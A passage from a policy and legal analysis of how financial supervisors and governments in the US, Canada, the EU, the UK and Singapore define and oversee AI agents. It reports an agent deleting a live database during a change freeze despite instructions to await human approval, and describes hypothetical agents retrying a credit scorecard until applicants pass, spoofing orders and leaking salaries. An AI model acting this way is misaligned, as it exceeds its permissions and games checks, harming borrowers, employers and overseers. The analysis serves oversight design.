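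LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, identifies another problem with laws that depend on intent. US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. An agent might discover that placing and withdrawing orders moves the price in its favour, even though no person planned this. The CFTC reminded firms in December 2024 that existing requirements apply to AI, but did not explain whose intention would count. LexBlog notes that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, so a firm would take a considerable risk by relying on the agent's independence as a defence. A private investor who had only told an agent to make money would have a better argument, and the prosecutor would have to look for evidence of intent in the investor's instructions.

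## Bank and broker guidance that names AI agents

On 17 April 2026, three US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. All three adopted the same text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Unlike the trading rules, which cover many AI agents without mentioning them, it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

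### A narrower definition of "model"

Under the new guidance, a model is a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into numerical estimates. A typical example is a scorecard that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a customer's debts. It also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" if their design and use don't rely on such theories.

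The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and it also covered mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the new definition appears intended to cover fewer systems. The supervisors also dropped the instruction to review each model at least once a year, without setting a new interval, and they expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

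Whether the exclusion for fixed rules applies may depend on how the rule was chosen. A bank's software might refuse every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. No theory underpins that rule if a manager picked 40% because it was a round number. But if analysts picked it after studying which past borrowers defaulted, the rule arguably rests on statistical theory, even though the code is identical. The bank could still argue that a single threshold isn't "complex".

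### What the exclusion changes

The guidance advises banks on how to test, validate, monitor and inventory their models. It still applies to machine learning that is neither generative nor agentic. For anything the guidance excludes, the Federal Reserve tells banks to choose controls based on their own risk management and governance practices. Generative and agentic tools therefore remain subject to the general expectations that apply to banks, as Sullivan & Cromwell explains.

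Falling within the definition also has milder consequences than under most of the laws covered so far. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank whose agent discriminated against borrowers could not use the guidance's exclusion of agents as a defense.

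### A lending agent that calls a scorecard

The boundary is hardest to apply when one product combines both kinds of software. For example, a bank's lending agent that runs on a language model might ask an applicant for payslips, read the income from them, send the figures to a conventional scorecard and draft an offer if the score is high enough. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent, even though the agent decides when to call the scorecard and which figures to send.

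The scorecard could pass all its tests and still perform badly in this arrangement. Suppose the bank tested it with one set of figures per person and found that it passes 5% of the applicants it should refuse. The agent has instructions to help customers complete their applications, so after a refusal it tries again with overtime included, then a bonus, then rent from a lodger. If the errors in these four attempts were independent, about 19% of the unsuitable applicants would pass at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). Attempts for the same person aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but extra attempts can only raise it above 5%.

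The guidance covers part of this problem indirectly. It treats input quality as a source of model risk and warns that even a sound model can be risky if misused. It also recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. Someone validating the scorecard would have good reason, then, to examine how the agent calls it. But the guidance doesn't cover what the agent does without the scorecard, such as dropping an applicant who is slow to send a payslip or putting the wrong interest rate in an offer.

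Banks also check a model by comparing its predictions with what later happened. If defaults rose unexpectedly, the bank would know that something was wrong, but not whether the scorecard or the agent had caused the problem. The comparison would also miss creditworthy people whom the agent discouraged from applying, because they have no loan to repay.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would assess the agent and the scorecard together if their joint output materially influenced the decision, while the US guidance lets a bank treat them separately. Even the scorecard now has less specific guidance, because the OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

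### Agentic AI without a definition

The guidance does not define "agentic AI", so a bank has to decide which systems the exclusion covers. For example, a bank might use a conventional machine-learning system that scores card payments for fraud and blocks suspicious ones without human approval. The system has high action autonomy on the OECD's scale, but it doesn't fit NIST's description of an agent because it contains no generative model. If the system counts as agentic, the bank can disregard the guidance's advice on validating it.

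The guidance is better read as still covering the fraud system. The system makes one numerical estimate and then follows a fixed rule about what to do, and the guidance already addresses decisions based on a model's output. If the guidance didn't cover such systems, a bank could exempt a model by automating the response to its output, even though automation makes errors harder to catch.

Applied to the five test systems, the guidance gives these results if a bank uses them:

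| Test system | Is it a "model" within the guidance? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé scorer | Probably | It learned to produce a numerical estimate, though the bank may consider it immaterial |
| Hiring agent | No | It is agentic |
| Benefits rule engine | No | Similar software at a bank would only execute fixed rules |
| Trading agent | No | It is generative, but a conventional pricing model that it consults would be inside |
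| General office agent | No | It is both generative and agentic, regardless of its use |

The guidance covers neither the rule engine nor the agents, because the supervisors considered fixed rules too simple to need it and agents too new for it.

### The case for waiting and the case against

Much of the case for waiting to issue guidance is technical. A validator can compare a scorecard's estimate with whether the borrower repaid, but an agent produces messages, document requests and tool calls, which often have no single correct version. The agent's supplier may also replace the language model before the bank has finished testing the old one. Rules written for today's agents could soon be outdated. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators have signalled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical,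 but adds that banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have usable tools.

The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the supervisors removed the framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in sequence, each one's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread before anyone notices, and it is harder to say who was responsible.

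The exclusion also gives banks the least specific guidance on the systems they understand least, which they may soon use for more important work. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) describes a May risk report in which the OCC found that banks were taking a "measured approach" and generally keeping humans involved. Banks mostly used generative and agentic AI to raise productivity and improve customer service, but the OCC said they might consider also using it for "material financial decisions".

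Unlike the federal bank agencies, state attorneys general have asked Congress for more supervision, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

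Waiting is reasonable for detailed rules on validation, since nobody has a settled method for testing agents. It is harder to justify for basic controls, because a bank can list its agents, name a person responsible for each one and limit what the agents may do, regardless of which language model is current.

In April the supervisors promised to issue a request for information, a public call for evidence that often precedes new guidance, "in the near future". They said it would consider banks' use of AI, "including generative AI and agentic AI and AI-based models". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the supervisors do not appear to have issued it by early December. The announcement lists agentic AI without describing it, so it does not show which systems the supervisors would count as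 agents.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

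The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Despite the title, the document is about ordinary bank AI. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

The framework partly fills the gap the exclusion left. The OCC (2026) says the April principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic ones. It suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may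 be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

This is a considerable change from the April guidance, which excludes most rule-based software because of how it works. It also shows that the OCC, unlike NIST, does not reserve the word "agent" for software with a generative model.

Examiners using the framework could ask much better questions about the lending agent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is and isn't meant to do, which data and systems it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must review them. For the lending agent, that record could set a limit of one scorecard call per applicant unless a loan officer approves another. This limit would prevent the repeated attempts described above.

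The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank might let the agent request payslips while a person monitors it, but require approval for each offer because an offer is harder to take back. The OCC also suggests that banks prepare for outside agents that use their services, such as a customer's agent applying for a loan.

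Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It also guides only the OCC's examiners, so two banks with different supervisors could face different questions about the same lending agent.

### Brokers and Singapore's financial firms

FINRA named AI agents to draw US brokers' attention to them. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, describes them as systems that can complete tasks for a user autonomously, planning and acting without predefined rules. That description fits the trading agent and the general office agent, but not the OCC's example of a rules-based agent.

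FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or mishandle sensitive data. An agent's long series of steps can also be hard to trace, and a general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge that securities work requires. FINRA suggests that firms consider monitoring agents' access to systems, recording their actions and restricting what they can do. FINRA's report creates no new obligations, but its existing rules on supervising a brokerage apply whether or not the firm uses AI. A broker must therefore supervise a product's use even if it hasn't decided whether the product is "agentic".

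The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed broader guidelines on AI risk in a November 2025 consultation. They would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and apply stricter controls to riskier uses.

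Under the Singapore proposal, the same guidelines would cover the lending agent and its scorecard, assuming the scorecard counts as AI. A bank would have no reason to argue about how to separate the two. But guidelines broad enough to cover both can give only general advice on either, so the bank would still have to work out how to test an agent that keeps trying until an applicant passes.

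## Definitions in government purchasing and use of AI

Governments also buy AI, and as buyers they can set conditions that are not in any statute. A public body can refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier keeps logs or gives notice of changes, and it can tell its staff how to use the software. These terms apply only to what the government buys or uses, and they are hard for outsiders to enforce. For example, if an agency's software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person is not a party to the agency's contract with the supplier.

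The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set out the main US terms in two memoranda issued on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Memo 25-21* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), covers how they buy it. Both bind agencies rather than companies, and neither applies to national security systems. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) describes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures that officials can follow.

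### What counts as AI for a US agency

M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019. One part of that definition covers systems designed to act rationally, including "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning, making decisions and acting. Federal law therefore mentioned software agents well before language models could run them. However, the definition does not treat agents separately from other AI systems, and neither does M-25-21 or its companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22.

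OMB narrows the definition by excluding "robotic process automation" (software that repeats a fixed office routine) and other systems that follow only rules written by people. The definition therefore covers an agent that chooses its own steps to copy figures from a claim form into a database, but not a script that always copies them in the same order.

In other respects OMB's approach is broader than the European Commission's. M-25-21 states that no system is too simple to qualify as AI, whereas the Commission excludes some simple prediction systems. A credit scorecard that learned its weights through ordinary regression would probably count as AI in a US agency, but its status under the EU AI Act is open to dispute. OMB also includes systems with no autonomy, so having a human review its output doesn't take a system outside the definition.

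### The "high-impact" test

Most of M-25-21's safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health, safety, and access to housing, credit, work or government services. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the category merges the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories.

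The word "principal" makes this test harder to meet than the one in Colorado's law, which covers any factor that is more than trivial and affects the outcome. An official could argue that an agent's summary of a claim was only one of several things they considered. M-25-22 makes that argument a little easier, because a footnote describes high-impact output as "the primary basis" for a decision, which suggests that only one basis can qualify. But the same footnote adopts the meaning in M-25-21, so M-25-21's wording should prevail.

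A use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the category by having someone approve the result. M-25-21 also notes that AI can create risks when nobody notices a decision, such as when it performs a background task or "silently declines to take an action". This description fits an agent working through a mailbox well. If the agent never forwards a disabled veteran's request, the veteran gets nothing and there is no refusal for anyone to review.

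OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. These uses include ruling on applications for federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, and screening candidates for federal jobs, so a federal agency's résumé scorer or hiring agent would normally count as high-impact. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, but the agency must publish a summary of each determination. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually.

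Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer the people affected a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

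These duties have two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are also exempt, although the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption matters more for agents, because offices often introduce new software through pilots. An agent in a pilot could handle real claims before anyone had completed an impact assessment.

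M-25-21 handles changes to an agent more simply than the EU AI Act does. A "significant modification" is an update to the AI, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. It doesn't matter whether the supplier planned the change. If an agency tested an agent that drafted letters and then let it issue payments, the old tests would be a poor guide to the new risk, so the reassessment procedures in the impact assessment should apply.

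### When an agent arrives in an office software update

M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. OMB tells agencies to ask two questions:

1. Is the product widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for the agency?
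2. Does it have substantial purposes or functions other than AI?

A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably pass both parts and be exempt, but one that people use primarily for its AI functions probably would not.

Suppose an agency bought an ordinary office suite in 2024, and a 2026 update adds an agent that can search mail, edit files and fill in web forms. On a literal reading, the exclusion still applies because the suite remains on general sale and includes a word processor and a spreadsheet. The agency's staff would then have something close to the general office agent without anyone having decided to buy one.

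The exclusion makes sense for spelling correction, since a purchasing review of every minor feature would waste officials' time. It works badly for agents because it depends on the rest of the product, and an agent that can delete files is no safer when it is sold with spreadsheet software.

As a partial remedy for products that M-25-22 covers, OMB says agencies should consider requiring suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features or components. OMB also encourages contracts that let an agency return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. An agency that treated its office suite as exempt would have had no reason under the memorandum to ask for either term.

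The suite's status could change if staff came to use it mainly for the agent, but an agency would need usage records to notice this. The best time to check is when the contract is renewed, because M-25-22 then applies to products that do not meet the exclusion. Under a three-year contract, that check could still come long after the agent was added.

M-25-21 closes much of this gap. It covers AI that agencies use, however they acquired it, and applies to the AI function rather than the whole product. If a benefits officer tells the new agent to sort disability claims into likely approvals and refusals, that use is probably high-impact, even though the agent came with a word processor. If someone told the chief AI officer about the use, the agency would have to test and assess it.

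### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, published two drafts of an AI contract clause in 2026 before issuing the final version. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and used a statutory definition that excludes common commercial products. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) proposed a narrower clause in June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version applied only when a large language model processed government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products and those whose role was "incidental" to what the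 agency was buying.

Suppliers couldn't tell which products the exemption covered. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from an association of government contractors, asked whether business software with an AI "copilot" would qualify. It also pointed out that many products send requests to a language model hosted elsewhere, so "embedded" might not describe them. Two office agents could then do identical work under different rules because one supplier hosted its model separately. The Coalition wanted GSA to exempt both.

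By contrast, GSA's final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, lists "agentic system" among the covered products, along with chatbots and generative assistants. For the clause to apply, the language model must be a material feature of the product, and government data must go into it or come out of it. The alert describes no new or revised definitions concerning agents, so a contracting officer would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "agentic".

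M-25-22 exempts the updated office suite because it has substantial functions besides AI, but GSA's clause can cover it because the agent is a material feature. GSA's test is better for agents, since a product's other functions don't remove the risk from its agent.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", which lets contracting officers depart from GSA's usual regulations before formal rulemaking. It binds a supplier only once it is in the supplier's contract, and officers can choose whether to amend existing contracts. The agency that bought its office suite in 2024 might therefore still have to negotiate to add the clause.

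Several of the terms would help that agency:

- The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts with a click. An employee who clicks "agree" when the new agent appears can't sign away the government's protections.
- The supplier must report, within seven days, a material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes outputs less accurate.
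- The government can suspend use of the language model at any time. The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.

The seven-day notice is less useful when an update gives an agent a new capability than when it makes the model worse. If an update lets an agent delete files, the agency could call this a weaker behavioural constraint, but the supplier could call it a new feature that leaves every existing safeguard in place. The notice may also arrive after the change. OMB suggests notice before a change, but agencies only have to consider asking for it.

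The clause applies only to systems that use a language model, so it excludes the benefits rule engine and a résumé scorer built on older machine learning. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally. If a consultant's agent reads agency files to write a report, whether the clause applies may therefore depend on whether the contracting officer has identified that use as covered.

### Canada's test of what the software replaces

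Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines the systems it covers by their role in an official's decision, rather than by how the software works. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued it in 2019 and revised it in 2025. It covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including rule-based systems and machine learning. The technology must contribute to an administrative decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit or a permit.

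A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before putting such a system into use, and must publish the results. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
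| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

The benefits rule engine's level would depend on its use. If it only decided which claimants received a reminder first, it might score 20% on the questionnaire and stay at Level I. If it refused claims for a small one-off heating grant, it might score 40%, which is Level II, and could refuse them by itself. If it decided disability pensions, it might score 58% and reach Level III, where an official would have to make the final decision. An engine whose errors could cause permanent harm might score 80% and reach Level IV.

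The questionnaire also gives separate points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting experts and checking data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its impact score. This would lower the pension engine's score from 58% to 49.3% (58 × 0.85), which would return the engine to Level II and remove the requirement for a person to decide.

The discount encourages departments to take precautions, and good ones should reduce wrong refusals. But a wrong refusal harms a pensioner just as much however many experts the department consulted. It would be safer if the discount reduced the paperwork but left the human decision in place.

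The Directive's most useful requirement for agents is that a Level III or IV system have specific points at which people intervene. A department would have to choose those points before an agent started work, instead of relying on one approval at the end. The department must also review its assessment when the system's functions or scope change. However, the questionnaire is designed for a fairly stable system that contributes to an identifiable decision. An office agent might summarise a claim on Monday and recommend refusing a similar one on Tuesday because an employee worded the request differently.

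### The same software under the US and Canadian definitions

The two approaches give almost opposite results for the simplest and the most flexible of the test systems, assuming that a federal body uses each:

| Use | US: M-25-21 | Canada: the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule engine refuses claims | Not AI, because people wrote every rule | Covered, because it replaces an official's judgement |
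| General office agent tidies meeting notes | AI, but not high-impact | Not covered, because it contributes to no administrative decision |
| General office agent recommends which claims to refuse | AI, and presumed high-impact if officials mainly rely on it | Covered, because it assists an official's judgement |

Canada's definition handles the rule engine better because it does not depend on how the software was built. The US definition includes the note-taking agent, which may seem excessive but is useful in practice because the agent already counts as AI when an employee first gives it a claim to assess, so the agency may have it in an inventory. Under Canada's Directive, the same request turns an ordinary office tool into an automated decision system, and the department may not notice.

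The landlord who uses the office agent to choose tenants falls outside both documents, because neither governs private users.

### European contract clauses and British advice

Public bodies in the EU can use model contract clauses when they buy AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and the light version is for other AI. The clauses are voluntary, but they bind a supplier who signs a contract containing them.

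The delay to the Act's high-risk requirements makes the full version more useful. A city that buys a hiring agent in early 2027 could require automatic logs, technical documentation and human oversight by contract, months before the Act requires them in December. If the supplier failed to provide them, the city could use the contract's remedies without waiting for a regulator.

The clauses use the Act's definitions, so they have the same limits. They do not set separate requirements for agents, and the benefits rule engine is probably not an AI system under those definitions. A city could still cover the engine by adding a sentence to the contract that applies the clauses to it, without waiting for new legislation to change the Act's definition.

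The UK government's AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025, gives civil servants advice instead of contract terms. One of its ten principles is meaningful human control "at the right stages". The Playbook says people should validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI. It also says that nobody can review every output of some tools, such as chatbots, as it appears, so teams should exercise control at other stages, such as by testing before launch.

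That makes sense for a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections. For an agent, the right stage would often be just before an action that is hard to reverse. The Playbook supports this approach but is not binding, so a department that ignored it would not break any rule unless another law or policy required the same thing.

### Logs, approvals, permissions and stopping

The binding documents mostly ask for controls on AI in general, which agencies must then adapt to agents:

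| Document | Whom it binds | Records | Human approval | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Processes for tracing results, where possible | Oversight suited to the use | A fail-safe, when practicable |
| GSA's final clause | Suppliers whose contracts include it | Evidence that the supplier complies | Depends on how the agency uses the product | The government can suspend use at any time |
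| Canada's Directive | Federal departments | Documentation of the system's decisions | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Backup plans at the higher levels |
| EU model clauses, full version | Suppliers who agree to them | Automatic logs | Oversight built into the system | Overseers can interrupt the system |

GSA's March draft came closest to requiring a record designed for agents. It would have required any system that used "agentic processes" to summarise the steps between the data it received and the result, including its decision points and sources. The summary would have helped an official understand why an agent recommended refusing a claim, but it would have been weak evidence in a dispute because the system would have written it about itself. A log kept by separate software would show which files the agent opened and what it sent, even if the agent's summary was wrong.

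Suppliers objected that they couldn't always provide so much detail. The Coalition told GSA in August that companies building on another firm's language model could not compel that firm to disclose intermediate steps. This objection is fair for steps inside the model but less convincing for tool calls, because the company that connects an agent to a mailbox can usually record each message the agent reads or sends without the model developer's help.

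The March draft could also have weakened limits on agents. It barred an AI system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's own discretionary policies, and gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". A supplier that had set its agent to refuse bulk deletions might have had to remove that limit. In June, as Crowell & Moring explain, GSA restricted the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

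The right to suspend a product does not necessarily let an agency stop an agent in the middle of a task. If an agent is sending 5,000 incorrect benefit letters, a contracting officer's notice may reach the supplier after the last letter has gone out. The agency needs its own way to stop the agent, and someone on duty who knows when to use it. The fail-safe in M-25-21 could mean such a control, but an agency could also argue that a daily sending limit was enough, or that neither was practicable.

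Permissions receive the least attention in the OMB memoranda. Neither memorandum requires an agency to restrict what an agent can open, change or send. Officials would have to derive such limits from the general duties on risk and security, and could write them into the contract. For example, the contract could require that the office agent start with permission only to read files, and that the agency consent in writing to each further permission. A software update could then still deliver a new agent, but it couldn't give the agent access to the payment system without that consent.

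## Whether the law needs a separate category for AI agents

Few of the laws covered so far mention AI agents, and people who write and study such laws disagree about whether agents need their own legal category. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who tried in 2026 to define "agentic AI" in California law, argued that lawmakers must distinguish between tools with different authority, capabilities and risks. The European Commission considers its existing definitions sufficient. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 US states that could affect private companies' AI, and listed uncertainty over definitions as a core challenge.

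The case for a separate category depends on four claims:

1. Most current definitions cover one output about one person.
2. An agent can do harm through a sequence of actions that includes no such output.
3. Lawmakers can define agents precisely enough.
4. Naming agents in law would bring better oversight than existing duties do.

The claims about gaps in current law hold up better than the claims about the remedy.

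### Definitions that require an output about a person

California already keeps an inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" in its state agencies. *SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Cabaldon's bill, quotes the definition used for the inventory. An automated decision system issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", which someone uses to assist or replace a discretionary human decision. New York City's definition is nearly identical. An agent that moves files around a state agency doesn't score anyone, so California can leave it out of the inventory.

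Other laws already cover actions without needing the word "agent". Colorado's law applies to a "decision, determination, or action", the White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI also includes actions, and EU financial law applies whenever software sets any part of an order. However, they apply only in areas such as housing, work, public services or trading. The claim is therefore true of some important laws, but many agents fall outside the others because of the area they work in.

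### Harm without a decision about anyone

In 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database. According to a Fortune article that the committee quotes, the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze on changes and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

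Nobody had asked the agent to assess those executives, so the laws on consequential decisions and hiring tools would not apply. In the EU, the agent would count as an AI system but probably not a high-risk one. Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply either, since the agent made no decision about a person.

A leak can be harder to spot because every step may look normal. Suppose a manager tells the general office agent to prepare a contractor for a meeting. The agent reads the project folder, which includes a list of salaries, copies the useful material into a shared document and sends the contractor a link. The agent has permission to read the folder and to create and share documents. An auditor who checked each step separately might find nothing wrong, even though the contractor now has the salaries.

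Agents can do serious harm that the rules on automated decisions don't cover, but other law may still apply. Under the GDPR, the accidental loss or disclosure of personal data is a breach, whether a person or an agent caused it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that affect agents, treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It would not help a company in Lemkin's position, because only individuals can claim under it, and they can claim for destroyed data only if they don't use that data professionally. The company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

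### Counting actions and grading autonomy

A definition based on a number of actions can be precise and still cover the wrong systems. Suppose a law defined an AI agent as a system that takes more than ten actions without human approval. A company whose hiring agent needs 45 actions to fill a vacancy could avoid the law by making the agent pause after every nine until a recruiter clicked "continue", even if the recruiter read nothing. The law would also cover a harmless script that sorts 500 holiday photos into folders.

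It's also unclear what one action is. An agent can delete 2,000 files with one command or with 2,000, and a programmer can bundle ten tool calls into one. A single unapproved payment of €1 million would never reach the threshold. A drafter could add that approvals must be meaningful and that trivial tasks don't count, but whether a system fell into the category would then depend mostly on those additions and very little on the number.

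Researchers have proposed scales of autonomy instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. The paper illustrates the scale with an example agent that is asked at every level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The agent's capabilities stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

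Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. This helps engineers, who can choose a level that suits the task, but it is awkward for legislators because a company can change the level with a setting. If a law applied only when the user was an observer, a company could add an approval screen and call the user an approver. A user who approves everything without reading it is an observer in practice, so an inspector would have to study users' behaviour as well as the settings.

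Different scales can also put the same product at different levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys these scales and explains that some grade the agent's performance of tasks, some its role towards the user, and some the user's role towards the agent. For example, a hiring agent might be able to fill a post unaided, but its employer requires a recruiter to approve each message. That agent would score high on the first kind of scale and lower on the last. If a statute referred only to "high autonomy", the employer could choose whichever scale was more convenient.

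Definitions that grade several features avoid some of these problems. In a 2023 paper on the harms of increasingly agentic systems, Alan Chan and colleagues describe agency as a matter of degree in four respects: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world, how strongly it pursues objectives, and how far ahead it plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales that partly overlap with these. They argue that without gradations, regulators would apply the same standards to very different agents. They suggest that an agent that only executes a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need strict safety checks and monitoring.

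That is a good argument for grading the safeguards, but it doesn't settle who the law covers. If a statute added the grades together, a trading agent with great power over one narrow task could get the same total as an office assistant with little power over many, even though the trading agent needs limits on its orders and the assistant needs limits on which files it can open. Grades work better in guidance that tells a company which controls to use, where a borderline score adds an extra check rather than deciding whether the company has any duties at all.

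### Definitions in words

SB 1106 shows how difficult the drafting is. The June version covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning systems whose output involves chance, and only if the system could divide up multistep goals, carry out actions, and get outside its own network or the user's. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that supported the bill if amended, objected that the word "stochastic" describes today's language models and could exempt equally dangerous agents built differently. Enforcement agencies would also have had to establish how stochastic a product was. The group added that the definition would exclude an agent that could act and use outside services but couldn't leave the network by itself.

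The group's own alternative has a different gap because it refers to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", which, read literally, excludes a single agent with access to every file in an office. The committee suggested broader and more readable wording that covers "one or more agents" and includes systems that act "semi-autonomously", but this wording uses the word "agent" to define agentic AI.

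The legislature amended the bill in July. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) would define agentic AI as an AI system that can work towards an abstract or multi-step goal, which it "independently" divides into tasks or delegates. The system must also adjust its behaviour to results without waiting for the user, and be able to act in the world. The examples of acting include executing code, making purchases and "operating outside its own", where the sentence ends with a noun missing.

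The July text excludes a system that both responds only to direct prompts and "lacks network egress or shell access", meaning that it can't send data out of its network or run commands on the computer. An agent that staff start with a typed request and that can reach one internal database through one tool might meet both conditions. It would then fall outside the definition, even though it could delete every record in that database.

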